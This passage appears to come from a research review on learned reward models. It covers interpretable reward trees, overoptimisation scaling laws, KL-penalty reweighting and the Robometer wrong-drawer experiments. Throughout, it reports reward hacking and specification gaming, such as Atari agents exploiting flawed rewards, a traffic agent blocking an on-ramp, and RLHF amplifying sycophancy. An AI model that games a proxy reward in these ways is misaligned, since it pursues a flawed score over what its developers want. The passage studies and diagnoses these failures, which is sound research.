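To see what a node computes, Kalra and Brown started with a blank image, switched on one pixel at a time and recorded how much the routing probability changed. These nodes had no convolutional layer, so each pixel's effect depends directly on its weight, and the resulting heatmap is close to a picture of what the node computes. In the tree with interpolating leaves for the smaller grid, the top node separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. One lower node distinguished 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1, and the other distinguished 0s from 3s by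 the left curve of the 0 and the middle cusp of the 3. The leaf rewards were close to the true values of the digits.

The tree with class leaves had a fault that was visible in its list of leaf rewards. Two leaves gave a reward of 0 and the other two gave 3, so no digit could receive a reward of 1 or 2 from its most likely leaf. The policies trained on this tree were much worse. In the table, accuracy is the share of 25,000 held-out preferences that the reward predicted correctly, and return is a percentage of the best possible true return, averaged over 100 grids.

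| Reward | Digits 0–3: accuracy | Digits 0–3: return | Digits 0–9: accuracy | Digits 0–9: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolating leaves, average | 96.5% | 98.1% | 90.8% | 97.3% |
| Interpolating leaves, likeliest leaf | 94.1% | 95.3% | 81.8% | 92.9% |
| Class leaves, average | 77.6% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Class leaves, likeliest leaf | 77.1% | 71.7% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Neural network | 99.2% | 99.5% | 92.4% | 97.7% |

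Trees with interpolating leaves trained policies almost as good as the network's when the agent used the average over leaves. Using only the most likely leaf lowered the return by 3 to 4 percentage points. With class leaves, both methods gave the same return, and on the smaller grid Kalra and Brown found that nearly every routing probability was close to 0 or 1. Such sharp routing makes a tree easy to trace with either method, but the class-leaf tree also had the worse reward.

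The larger tree was much harder to understand. Its top node roughly separated digits with vertical strokes from digits with curves, but 2, 3, 5 and 8 appeared on both sides, apparently depending on the handwriting. Kalra and Brown could see some trends further down but could not work out exactly how the tree routed each digit. The aircraft trees were slightly larger than this one but easier to read, because each of their nodes tests one named quantity, while each node in the digit tree weighs all 784 pixels.

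### Breakout and Beam Rider

For two Atari games, Kalra and Brown used recorded play from the 2019 study that introduced T-REX, the neural-network method they chose as a baseline. Each tree had three nodes with convolutional layers and four interpolating leaves, with rewards between 0 and 1. Pixel heatmaps had given mixed results in Atari before, so they sorted the recorded screens at each node by the probability of being routed left, then looked at those with the highest and lowest probabilities.

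The sorting first revealed that some leaves were unreachable. In Breakout, both lower nodes sent every screen to the left, so only two of the tree's four leaves were reachable. The Beam Rider tree had one unreachable leaf. Kalra and Brown therefore also trained versions with a penalty that pushes each node to send about half of its inputs each way.

In **Breakout**, the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball. The top node's list had screens with many missing bricks at one end and screens with few at the other. Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree detected when the ball hits a brick. The tree therefore rewarded missing bricks, which accompany good play because bricks disappear only when the ball hits them. This is another silent misalignment, since the agents' play seemed to follow the right goal. An agent that had already cleared many bricks could in principle keep collecting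 this reward without hitting any more, but the experiments did not test this.

In Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships. One node gave a reward of 1 to screens where a shot seemed about to hit a ship and 0 to screens where it had just hit one. A yellow flash marks each hit, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree had associated the flash with losing a life. When they later trained policies, agents in several runs moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without firing.

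This is the best example of a warning that came before the failure, because the trained policies did behave badly. The explanation is plausible, since an agent that neither hits ships nor gets hit will see few flashes. But it is incomplete, because the same node also gives high reward when a shot is about to hit, and an agent that never fires never earns that reward. Changing the faulty leaf and retraining would have been a stronger test. Some T-REX agents also survived without firing, and Kalra and Brown could not diagnose the problem in the T-REX network before training a policy.

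The scores are hard to interpret. The table gives both the mean over ten training runs and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and so depends less on a few lucky ones.

| Reward | Breakout: mean | Breakout: interquartile mean | Beam Rider: mean | Beam Rider: interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, average over leaves | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
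| Tree, likeliest leaf | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, average | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, likeliest leaf | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

The best tree result in each game came from averaging over the leaves, and Kalra and Brown suspect that a single leaf's reward is too sparse to guide an agent in a complex game. The evidence for this is weak, because averaging did worse in Breakout without the penalty and the results varied greatly between runs (the mean of 83.5 has a standard deviation of 130.9). T-REX scored far less than in the 2019 study, so some of the low scores may come from how Kalra and Brown trained the policies rather than from the rewards.

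Even if averaging trains better policies, it makes the tree harder to interpret, because the most likely path no longer gives the reward that the agent receives, and an error in an unlikely leaf can still affect training. Kalra and Brown acknowledge this trade-off. They also interpreted all the trees themselves, knowing the true reward, so their results don't show how often an independent reader would find such errors or raise false alarms.

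Limiting how many inputs each node uses can make the nodes easier to read. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a training penalty that concentrates each node's weights on a few inputs. The method has so far been tested only on trees that choose actions, not on reward trees.

### Readable reward models for language models

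Language models need a different approach, because testing a single word or similarly low-level input reveals little about the quality of an answer. Li (2025) first trained a large reward model to rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A decision tree three levels deep then uses the differences between two answers' ratings to predict which answer people prefer. Li also fitted such trees to the preferences of existing language models. The trees for human judges and GPT-4o tested helpfulness first, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B tested verbosity first, which suggests that this model overvalues long answers. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, Li's reward model scored 95.4, compared with 94.3 for the model it was built on.

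*Concept bottlenecks* replace the tree with a weighted sum. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, score each answer on ten named concepts, such as correctness, safety and verbosity, and choose the weights according to the prompt:

$$\hat R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, $c_k$ the score on concept k and $w_k$ its weight. If correctness has a weight of 2 and a score of 1, and verbosity has a weight of 0.5 and a score of 3, the reward is 3.5, and we can see that 1.5 of it came from verbosity. But the concept scores still come from a neural network. If its correctness score rises with a confident tone, the breakdown will hide the error by counting the reward for tone as reward for correctness.

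GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the method selected the most informative ones to request. This improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random requests did, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. Laguna and colleagues measured only these two kinds of accuracy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) evaluated their model only on preferences. They added answer length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as explicit inputs, which raised a standard measure of ranking quality from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84.

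Other reward models learn their own features, which are named afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and GPT-4o describes each one from texts that activate it. These names can be misleading. For example, a feature labelled "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of the texts that activate it is a stock closing line inviting further questions, so a policy might earn reward from that line without any ethical content. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than the larger models in the comparison, but that score is also based on preferences.

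Even an accurate list of contributions may not show what determines a reward model's score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, reports that in two production models the share of the score attributed to a component did not predict the size of that component's causal effect.

None of these evaluations compares predicted returns with a known true return, as experimenters can do with a game score. Two papers from 2026 come closer by using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from a small number of active factors that can only add to it. They tested three reward models by generating up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selecting the answer each model scored highest. With the newer of two base models,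 an ordinary reward model gave its selected answers higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the stand-in scored those answers lowest. The stand-in gave its highest scores to the answers selected by Duan and colleagues' model.

That experiment tests the reward model as a whole, not whether reading its factors would have predicted an error. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights does look suspicious, because it responds strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Factors can only add reward, so this one must raise the score of a useless answer, although other factors may still give a helpful answer a higher score.

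*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a readable reward more directly, but only after policy training. It compares a language model's answers before and after training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. The reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the reward model actually used. Beigi and colleagues then broke the reconstructed reward into features and penalised those that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking. In one experiment, this raised the stand-in true reward from 3.52 to 4.38 and cut the amount by which the flawed reward exceeded it from 1.86 to 0.41. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

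## How do reward errors change what the policy learns to do?

When a policy trains on a flawed learned reward, its predicted return usually keeps rising, while its true return rises at first and then falls. In 2018, agents trained on frozen reward models in Atari games showed this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the curve for language models and gives a formula for it.

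### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward, because human judges would have been too expensive for so many measurements. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

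They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. With a larger a, the gain rises faster at first, and with a larger b, it starts to fall earlier. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

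Larger reward models and more labels gave higher true reward and less overoptimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising KL divergence from the initial policy worked like stopping early. At any given distance from that policy, the penalty raised the predicted reward but left the true reward unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

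They could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward over the initial policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers. Even a perfect learner can only pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the highest of many draws from a normal distribution grows slowly with the number of draws. If p is 1, increasing M from 1,000 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.2σ. Allowing more divergence than log(pM) can't raise the gain further and risks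 overoptimisation.

The model assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, which is unrealistic because reward models are meant to generalise. Still, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 labels.

Training reward can also keep rising after answer quality starts to fall when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions, with rewards based on which criteria a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, judged each answer to meet. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's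 score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The stronger judge is only a stand-in for the true reward. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that is too strict by a constant amount would shift the curve down but could not turn a rise into a fall, though a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could. They therefore also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step made a shortcut for any single criterion less reliable. Over the last 200 steps, this raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak.

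True reward can fall further when the agent is more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine hand-written rewards, each slightly wrong, in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as the agents grew, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In a traffic task with the blocked on-ramp loophole described earlier, only large networks stopped a car from merging onto the highway. This change could not be predicted from the trend among smaller agents.

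In the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, the true reward of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence as that of one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between predicted and true reward was almost the same. They compared only two sizes, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000 and used rewards with specific loopholes that a larger network could learn to use.

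### Which errors grow

Some gap between predicted and true return would appear even if the errors were pure noise. Suppose the predicted return is the true return plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A trajectory whose predicted return is 10 above the mean has, on average, a true return only 5 above the mean, because selecting for high predictions also selects for noise that happens to be positive. But the average true return still rises with the predicted return. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that such noise cannot explain why the true return eventually fell in their experiments.

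To find out which errors do cause the fall, we can work out what training with a KL penalty does to each trajectory. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat G(\tau)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the initial policy and β is the strength of the penalty, called λ in the chatbot example. (This β has nothing to do with the judge's noise in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Now define a new distribution that multiplies the initial probability of each trajectory by an exponential factor, as the chatbot formula did for single answers:

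$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\hat G(\tau)/\beta}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $\hat G$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy under the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived this for language models and compared it to updating a belief, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole trajectories. It assumes the policy can produce any distribution over trajectories. A real policy can't control chance events or adjust every trajectory separately, so for most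 agents the formula is an approximation.

If we group the trajectories by outcome, the share of outcome c changes from $p_0(c)$ to

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat G/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat G/\beta}\big]}$$

When the penalty is strong, β is large, so $e^{\hat G/\beta}$ is close to $1+\hat G/\beta$. The fraction is then about 1 plus $1/\beta$ times the difference between the outcome's mean predicted return and the overall mean. Under this weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean predicted return is above the overall mean.

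Suppose a robot has to open the middle one of several drawers. It can succeed, open the wrong drawer, or fail some other way, usually by getting almost nothing done. The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Predicted return | Factor | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.72 | 35% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.51 | 25% |
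| Other failure | 65% | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 40% |

The average predicted return is initially 0.30. Success and the wrong-drawer failure both have higher predicted returns, so training makes them more common and the other failures less common. The wrong-drawer failure becomes more common even though the learned reward ranks success above it.

As the penalty weakens, the average predicted return rises, and an outcome's share grows only while its own predicted return is above that average. The wrong-drawer share peaks at 36% when β is about 0.13 and falls to 4% when β is 0.01. In this example, stronger optimisation would eventually remove most of the failure, but only because every wrong-drawer trajectory scores 0.61. If a third of them scored 0.95 and the rest 0.44, their mean would still be 0.61.

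| β | Average predicted return | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 38% | 52% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

This reproduces the overoptimisation curve. The predicted return rises all the way down the table, while the success rate nearly doubles and then collapses. Early on, the mean predicted return of each outcome determines which outcomes become more common. Later, only the trajectories with the highest predicted returns affect this.

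Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same argument to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a false claim, the change in its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;e^{\hat G/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat G/\beta}\big]}$$

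For an answer that either agrees or doesn't, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the initial probability of agreeing. A model that almost never endorses false claims therefore has little sycophancy to amplify, unless its rare sycophantic answers score extremely highly. A similar formula holds for best-of-n sampling. Shapira and colleagues trace the higher reward for agreement to the labels, because a reward model learns to favour agreement if the people who compare answers favour it. They found that agreement earned a higher reward on a substantial share of the prompts they tested.

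### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The predicted returns for success and the wrong drawer in the worked example come from Robometer, a real reward model that scores a robot's actions from eight camera frames and a written instruction. Luo and colleagues found that, before any training, it gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. They used Robometer to test whether the reweighting argument predicts what a robot learns.

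In the drawer task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open, and a wrong-object failure occurs when the arm fails the task and pulls that upper drawer open by more than another 20 millimetres. In the stacking task, the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a wrong-object failure occurs when it stacks a decoy cube instead. The simulator records which object moved, so the outcome does not depend on any reward model.

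The starting policy had learned the drawer task from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it on several rewards, with 5,040 practice runs each time. As a control, they used how far the middle drawer had actually opened as the reward. The table shows the average change in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 3 to 5 points either way.

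| Reward used for training | Training repeats | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five policies trained on Robometer succeeded more often and also opened the wrong drawer more often. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The control used the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of practice runs, so the learned reward must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. With three more repeats of each, the difference between the two rewards was 8.3 points (p = 0.0002).

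Luo and colleagues also ran a version with a different starting policy and drawer layout, and compared each test run before and after training. Over five repeats, 302 runs changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 changed from successes to wrong-drawer failures. As the worked example predicts, the movement was mostly out of the low-scoring group and into both of the others.

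Testing Robometer's accuracy would not have raised the alarm either, because its 85% accuracy at ranking successes above failures hid the 54% for wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and for the other 352 the figure was 91.4%:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850$$

Robometer recognises the kind of task but not which object the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues gave it the same videos with the instruction to pick up a cup, every outcome scored below 0.02. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, runs that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than runs that opened the top one (0.60). Subtracting the score under the top-drawer instruction from the score under the original instruction made the ranking worse.

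The failure also occurred on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on a real arm with a matching set of drawers, without further training. Each figure comes from 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 points more common in the Robometer group than in the trained control group, with an interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

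### How well the argument predicts training

To compare the formula with real training, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 runs until the average learned reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer on the drawer task, this predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight repeats, they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Other predictions were less accurate. For a reward that multiplied Robometer's score by that of a classifier trained to recognise success, the formula predicted a 27.7-point rise in success, but the policy gained 15.5. Reweighting only changes how often existing behaviours occur, so it can't account for the new behaviours that training a whole network creates.

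The formula fits better when the policy has few choices. In another set of experiments, the network stayed fixed, and training changed only how often the robot used each of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to generate its movements. Across 26 combinations of training run and test setting, predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. These predictions also used the measured gain in learned reward, so the results test whether the formula can predict which outcomes become more common for a given amount of optimisation, not how much optimisation a training run will achieve.

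These experiments also produced the kind of collapse shown in the lower rows of the second example. In one drawer run, the policy came to rely on the few noise sequences with the highest scores. Successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

### A check before training

The argument uses only the starting policy's behaviour and the learned reward, so it can give a warning before training begins. Luo and colleagues propose this check:

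1. Run the starting policy on the test cases.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the learned reward.
4. Raise a warning if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the outcomes they compete with.

An outcome should be compared with the outcomes it can replace as the policy changes. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other outcome, so it should be compared with the average of all runs. In the stacking task, the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so it should be compared with successful stacks.

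When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer scored stacks from one position, here called the second, higher than stacks from the other. The check therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when the decoy was in the second position and eliminate them when the cubes were swapped. It also predicted that decoy stacks would disappear in a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, because Robometer could distinguish blue from red.

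The table shows all nine tests. The score for the competing outcomes is averaged over all runs in the drawer task and over successful stacks in the stacking task.

| Test | Score of wrong-object failures | Score of competing outcomes | Prediction | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
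| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, other starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | increase* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoys second | 0.45 | 0.67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
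| Stacking, corrected Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

*Luo and colleagues made these two predictions after training and the other seven before it.

All nine predictions were right. The rise from 14% to 16% in the fifth row matches the change under the true completion reward, so the learned reward did not cause it. The stacking results are the strongest evidence, because Luo and colleagues correctly predicted that the same reward model and starting policy would give opposite results when only the position of the cubes changed.

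However, the result of the check depends on the choice of competitors. With the near-red decoy first, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 while the average of all runs was 0.34, so the rule for the drawer task would have given a false alarm. Applying the check requires knowing how the starting policy makes its choices, which may be harder to work out in a less tidy task.

The check needs 120 to 512 labelled runs, far fewer than the 5,040 in one training run. On the real robot, a person could supply the labels by watching the videos. But someone must first think of the wrong-object failure and define it, and the starting policy must already produce it often enough to measure. The check could not have found behaviour like the spinning arm in the Reacher task if the starting policy never spun its arm.

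The corrected Robometer in the table removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each run, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and renders the eight frames again, and Robometer scores the new frames. This requires no labels. On the drawer task, training with the corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

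Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than a millimetre, did much worse. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Gentler training doesn't solve the problem either, because wrong-drawer failures increased steadily with distance from the starting policy. Stopping early limited these failures but did not prevent them.

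The full training experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight repeats for each reward, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer task. Resetting the objects also requires a simulator that supports it, and resetting them fixes only one kind of error. It would not have helped the RoboCar agents that collected reward for facing away from the goal, because the car was the only object that moved.

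### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some flawed rewards train good policies, as the grid-world reward for hiding goal blocks did. Robometer confuses the two cubes in every stacking arrangement, but in two of the three its bias towards a position or colour happened to favour the target, and training raised success to 88% and 84%. Pan and colleagues found a similar case in the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose with network size.

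Whether an error does harm also depends on how the policy gets from its starting point to its destination. The reweighting formula describes only the destination, the best policy under a given penalty. Shang and colleagues study the route taken by policy gradient training. In the simplest version of their model, every output y has its own adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. During training, the score of each output changes at the rate

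$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat R(y)-\bar R\big]$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's current average learned reward. An output above the average gains and one below it loses, as under weak reweighting. But here the output's own probability multiplies the change, so a common output moves much faster than a rare one.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The best output's score grows at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82, and the mediocre one's grows at 0.1 × 1.62, which is 89 times faster. Soon the mediocre output has most of the probability and the best one is even rarer than before, even though the reward is correct. Under the reweighting formula, the best output's probability always rises relative to the mediocre one's.

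This is why a reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 can help. Shang and colleagues proved that, if the best output starts with a small probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ to reach it, while training on the wrong reward takes at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The ratio between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, even though the exponents are close.

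The same mechanism makes some moderate overpredictions harmful. If a bad output is common and its learned reward is above the average but below that of the best output, the policy can get stuck on the bad output. The learned reward still ranks the best output first, so checking only whether bad behaviour gets the highest score would miss this error. The RoboCar agent that settled for leaves with moderate reward and never consistently pursued the goal may have got stuck in a similar way, although its training algorithm differed from the one in the theory.

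The similarity between outputs also matters. If learning to produce the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, the policy doesn't necessarily get stuck. If learning either one makes the other less likely, the policy takes longer to reach the best output and may never do so.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each answer had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, training with the partial-credit reward could teach it only the easier one, while training with the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards usually worked well.

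All-or-nothing rewards are not always better. For some of the other pairs of constraints that Shang and colleagues tested, partial credit taught the model both constraints quickly, even though it was much less likely to meet one of them at the start. And if the model almost never meets both constraints at the start, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. They cite work in which training on partial credit first and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward did better than using the latter throughout.

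## What can be checked when true returns are scarce or unknown?

Developers who learn a reward from people rarely know the true return of every trajectory. They may have true outcomes for a sample, or only people's judgements, or no way to collect new labels. A few hundred labelled outcomes are enough for the check before training, and a person's ranking of some trajectories is enough for the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Other methods use the available evidence differently, and each misses certain errors.

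### Training an auditor on known outcomes

With enough true outcomes, developers can train a second model, an auditor, to predict when the learned reward is too high. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Trusting Imagined Futures* to choose training examples for a simulated robot arm. Each starting situation had one existing sequence of actions and four alternatives. A video model predicted what each sequence would look like, and a reward model scored the predicted videos from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring alternative could replace the existing sequence as an example for the policy to imitate, so an overrated sequence would teach the policy bad behaviour.

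To obtain true outcomes, Kong and colleagues ran four sequences from each of 8,000 starting situations in a simulator. This gave 32,000 pairs of a predicted video and a real execution, which they used to train and test both models. They computed the true score of each execution from five measurements between 0 and 1:

$$u=(0.35P+0.30G+0.20M+0.15E)\,(0.35+0.65S)$$

The score combines five measures: progress on the task (P), whether the robot handles the right object and goal (G), the quality of its grasping and placing (M), smoothness (E) and safety (S). The score can't exceed 0.339 if S is below 0.34, or 0.666 if P and G are both below 0.67. For example, if P and G are 0.9, M and E are 0.8, and safety is perfect, the score is 0.865. If the arm hits something and S falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.339.

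A trajectory counts as overestimated when its predicted score û and true score u meet three conditions:

$$\hat u\ge 0.58,\qquad u\le 0.42,\qquad \hat u-u\ge 0.20$$

A predicted score of 0.60 with a true score of 0.35 meets all three conditions. A predicted score of 0.50 with a true score of 0.10 does not, although its error is larger, because the reward model is less likely to select that sequence.

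The auditor is a small network with about 25,000 parameters. Its inputs are the reward model's predictions, measures of their uncertainty, and simple properties of the predicted video such as brightness, sharpness and movement. It learned from predictions on a separate dataset after the reward model was trained. Once trained, it needs no true outcomes. An alternative sequence replaces the existing one only if its predicted score is more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk score is at most 0.50.

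The table shows how each rule performed on 384 test situations and how often policies succeeded after imitating the examples the rule selected from a separate training set. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Selection rule | Replacements | Worse than the original | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing sequences | 0 | 0 | 73.25% |
| Highest predicted score | 310 | 219 | 74.23% |
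| Also require a lead of 0.15 | 186 | 121 | 74.78% |
| Also require the auditor's approval | 111 | 59 | 76.25% |

The audit raised success by 1.47 percentage points, but about half of that gain did not require an auditor. Kong and colleagues reached 75.55% success by keeping the same number of replacements and choosing those with the largest predicted lead. The audit's remaining advantage of 0.70 points is small, although it appeared in all three training runs.

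The auditor was useful but far from reliable. Only 23 of the 310 highest-scoring alternatives met the definition of overestimation. The 20% with the highest risk scores contained 14 of them, and the 20% with the lowest contained one. The auditor gave an overestimated alternative a higher risk score than one that was not overestimated about 77% of the time. More than half of the replacements it approved were still worse than the originals.

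The average true score was also almost the same with the audit (0.4602) as with the highest predicted score alone (0.4603), even though the audited examples trained better policies. One reason may be that the true score covers at most eight control steps, or 0.4 seconds. It measures how well a short movement went, so it can't fully predict whether a policy will complete a whole task.

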